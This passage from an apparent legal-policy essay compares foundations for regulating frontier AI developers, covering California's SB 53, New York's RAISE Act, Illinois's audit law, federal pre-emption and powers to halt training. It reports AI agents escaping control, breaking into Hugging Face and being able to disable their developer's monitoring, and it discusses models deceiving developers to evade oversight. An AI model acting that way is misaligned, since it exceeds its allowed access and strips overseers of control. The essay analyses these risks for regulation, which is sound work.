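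Nuclear licensing is stricter, because the company needs permission first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction and operation of reactors, keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a shutdown before anything goes wrong. In March 1979 it closed five reactors that were working normally and had hurt nobody, after finding an error in the calculations engineers used to check whether the pipes would survive an earthquake.

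This approach would regulate a large training run as a hazardous activity, much like storing a tank of chlorine. It fits the duty to regulate dangerous activities that the European Court of Human Rights applied in the case about the explosion at a rubbish tip. A state's duty to act can therefore rest on human rights, with rules on hazardous activities supplying much of what the state should do.

The strongest objection is that nobody knows how to set the threshold. Toxicologists know what 25 tonnes of chlorine can do to a town, but the computing power used to train a model is a much poorer guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he complained that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.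 He added that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so.

That is a reason to revise the threshold often and add tests of what a model can do, but it doesn't show that use is a better trigger, because a model can escape before anyone has chosen a use for it.

### Strict liability for dangerous work

Strict liability, which courts already apply to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, is another way of treating an activity as hazardous. Under a test that many American courts consult, an activity is *abnormally dangerous* if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training frontier models is uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it.

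The wording about reasonable care is a bigger problem. In 1990 the judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical through the Chicago suburbs in a leaking railway car. He reasoned that carelessness had caused the leak, so ordinary negligence law could deal with it.

California's allegations suggest the same answer for OpenAI. The California Attorney General calls the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of putting growth ahead of safety, which implies that a more careful company would have prevented it. Claimants would have a better case for strict liability against a developer that took every known precaution and still lost control. They would also need to show physical harm, which a break-in to a company's servers ordinarily doesn't cause.

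Even where strict liability applies, it does not entitle a regulator to enter the building before anything goes wrong.

### California's SB 53

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

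California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. The 10,000 chips that would reach the European threshold in about twelve days would take almost four months to reach California's. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, whether or not it releases the model. The heaviest duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

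The law defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in property damage, which excludes a fall in the value of shares. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

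- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes "storing" and "using" a model, which makes the developer's position similar to that of a chemical plant. Under the definition, a model can pose a catastrophic risk while it is still on the developer's servers and before anyone outside knows about it.

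Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or starting to use it "extensively" internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that including internal use widens developers' duties. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

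By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds instead of setting a level of acceptable risk. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for writing a lenient one, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument for letting developers revise their methods, but a less convincing one for letting them decide how much danger everyone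 else must accept.

SB 53's penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and only from large developers. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is 0.005 per cent of revenue per violation, compared with 3 per cent under the AI Act. But SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so California can still use the older laws on nuisance and unfair competition that it cites against OpenAI.

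### New York, Illinois and the threat from Washington

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law and would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

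The amendments dropped the ban on release and copied much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original also applied only to models that had taken more than $100 million of computing to train. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a revenue test now identifies the large developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the act as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The act therefore appears to cover a model that a company develops there but never releases.

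New York differs from California mainly in enforcement. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the act. The office can write further rules, so New York could make its requirements stricter without new legislation.

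In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier AI safety law and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws as essentially a national framework.

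Congress could replace that framework, because federal law can *pre-empt*, or override, state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump has tried to remove state laws without Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes his executive order of 11 December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court.

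Members of Congress have drafted at least two replacements. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording appears to cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate development. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

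A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would replace them with more. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a *duty of care*, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the government could also block unsafe models. A duty of care would go further than SB 53, because a developer could fully follow its own framework and still fail to act reasonably.

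### Which duties follow from which foundation?

The table sets five duties that people have proposed for frontier developers against the three possible justifications.

| Duty | Human rights | Product safety | Hazardous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before training ends | Justified as early due diligence, with no technical standard | Justified mainly for models that the developer means to release | Justified once the run passes a danger threshold |
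| Limits on internal use | Justified where the use could harm staff or outsiders | Hard to justify unless the law treats internal use like a release | Justified |
| Incident reports | Justified when people need to protect themselves or seek a remedy | Justified when other copies may have the same fault | Justified for near misses as well |
| Outside audits | Justified, because a company should not be the only judge of its effects on others | Justified as a check of the model against set requirements | Justified for the laboratory as well as the model |
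| A halt | Justified if nothing milder would protect people | Justified for sales and use by customers | Justified at any stage of the work |

**Testing during training.** A developer that plans to sell its model can leave most tests until the end of training and still protect its customers. Earlier tests are needed because a half-trained model may already be able to escape or help a thief who steals it, which is a danger of developing the model rather than selling it. SB 53 does not clearly require such tests, and the main commitment to them is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. California could fill the gap by requiring frameworks to name points during training at which the developer must stop and assess the model.

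A product inspector would have had little reason to look at the agents that could disable OpenAI's monitoring, because they worked inside the company. SB 53 requires the company to manage this risk and send the state summaries of its assessments, but doesn't require it to bar its agents from any particular system. A stricter rule might forbid developers to give agents control of the software that monitors them. Rights could justify the same rule where agents handle personal data, since the GDPR already requires companies to control who has access to such data.

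**Incident reports.** The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. These rules would cover an agent that read patients' records but not one that took over a dormant wiki without accessing personal data.

The regulator of an activity wants to hear about near misses as well as accidents, because near misses show where the next accident may come from. The Seveso directive encourages governments to report instructive near misses to the European Commission. SB 53's reporting duty is much narrower than its foundation would allow, because most of its definition of a *critical safety incident* requires actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety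 incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke into Hugging Face without deceiving anyone at OpenAI, and that the attack hurt nobody physically. The California Attorney General had to use subpoenas to ask about the company's other losses of control, and says OpenAI replied with little more than public information and redacted documents. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with his office. A duty to report every unauthorised escape, whether or not it hurt anyone, would have avoided much of that dispute.

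All three justifications support outside audits, but they suggest different kinds of auditor. A product auditor needs test results and access to the model. An auditor of a hazardous activity would also inspect the test environment, read the logs and interview staff. An auditor concerned with rights would want to hear from people outside the company.

In Illinois, auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. That could expose a developer that ignores its own policies, as California accuses OpenAI of doing, but it would not catch one whose policies were too weak.

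Authorities can use product law to take a model away from its customers, and Italy's order against ChatGPT shows that a rights regulator can do much the same. Stopping a training run, or the internal use of a finished model, fits most easily with regulation of the activity. A rights argument could also support such a halt, but the government would have to show that no lesser measure would work, because a halt burdens the company and everyone who might benefit from the model.

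SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. SB 53 has no such requirement. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Nonprofits are seeking a broader restriction in court. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes their suit against five leading companies as an attempt to halt further development. In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), one plaintiff describes the target as advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

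Any power to halt also needs a rule for when work may resume. In 1979, the owners of the five reactors knew they had to recalculate the stresses and strengthen any pipe supports that were too weak. An authority that stopped a developer after an escape could require it to rebuild the test environment and let outsiders try to break out. The conditions would be harder to write if the worry were the model's capabilities, because engineers have no agreed calculation that would show when a more capable model is safe to train.
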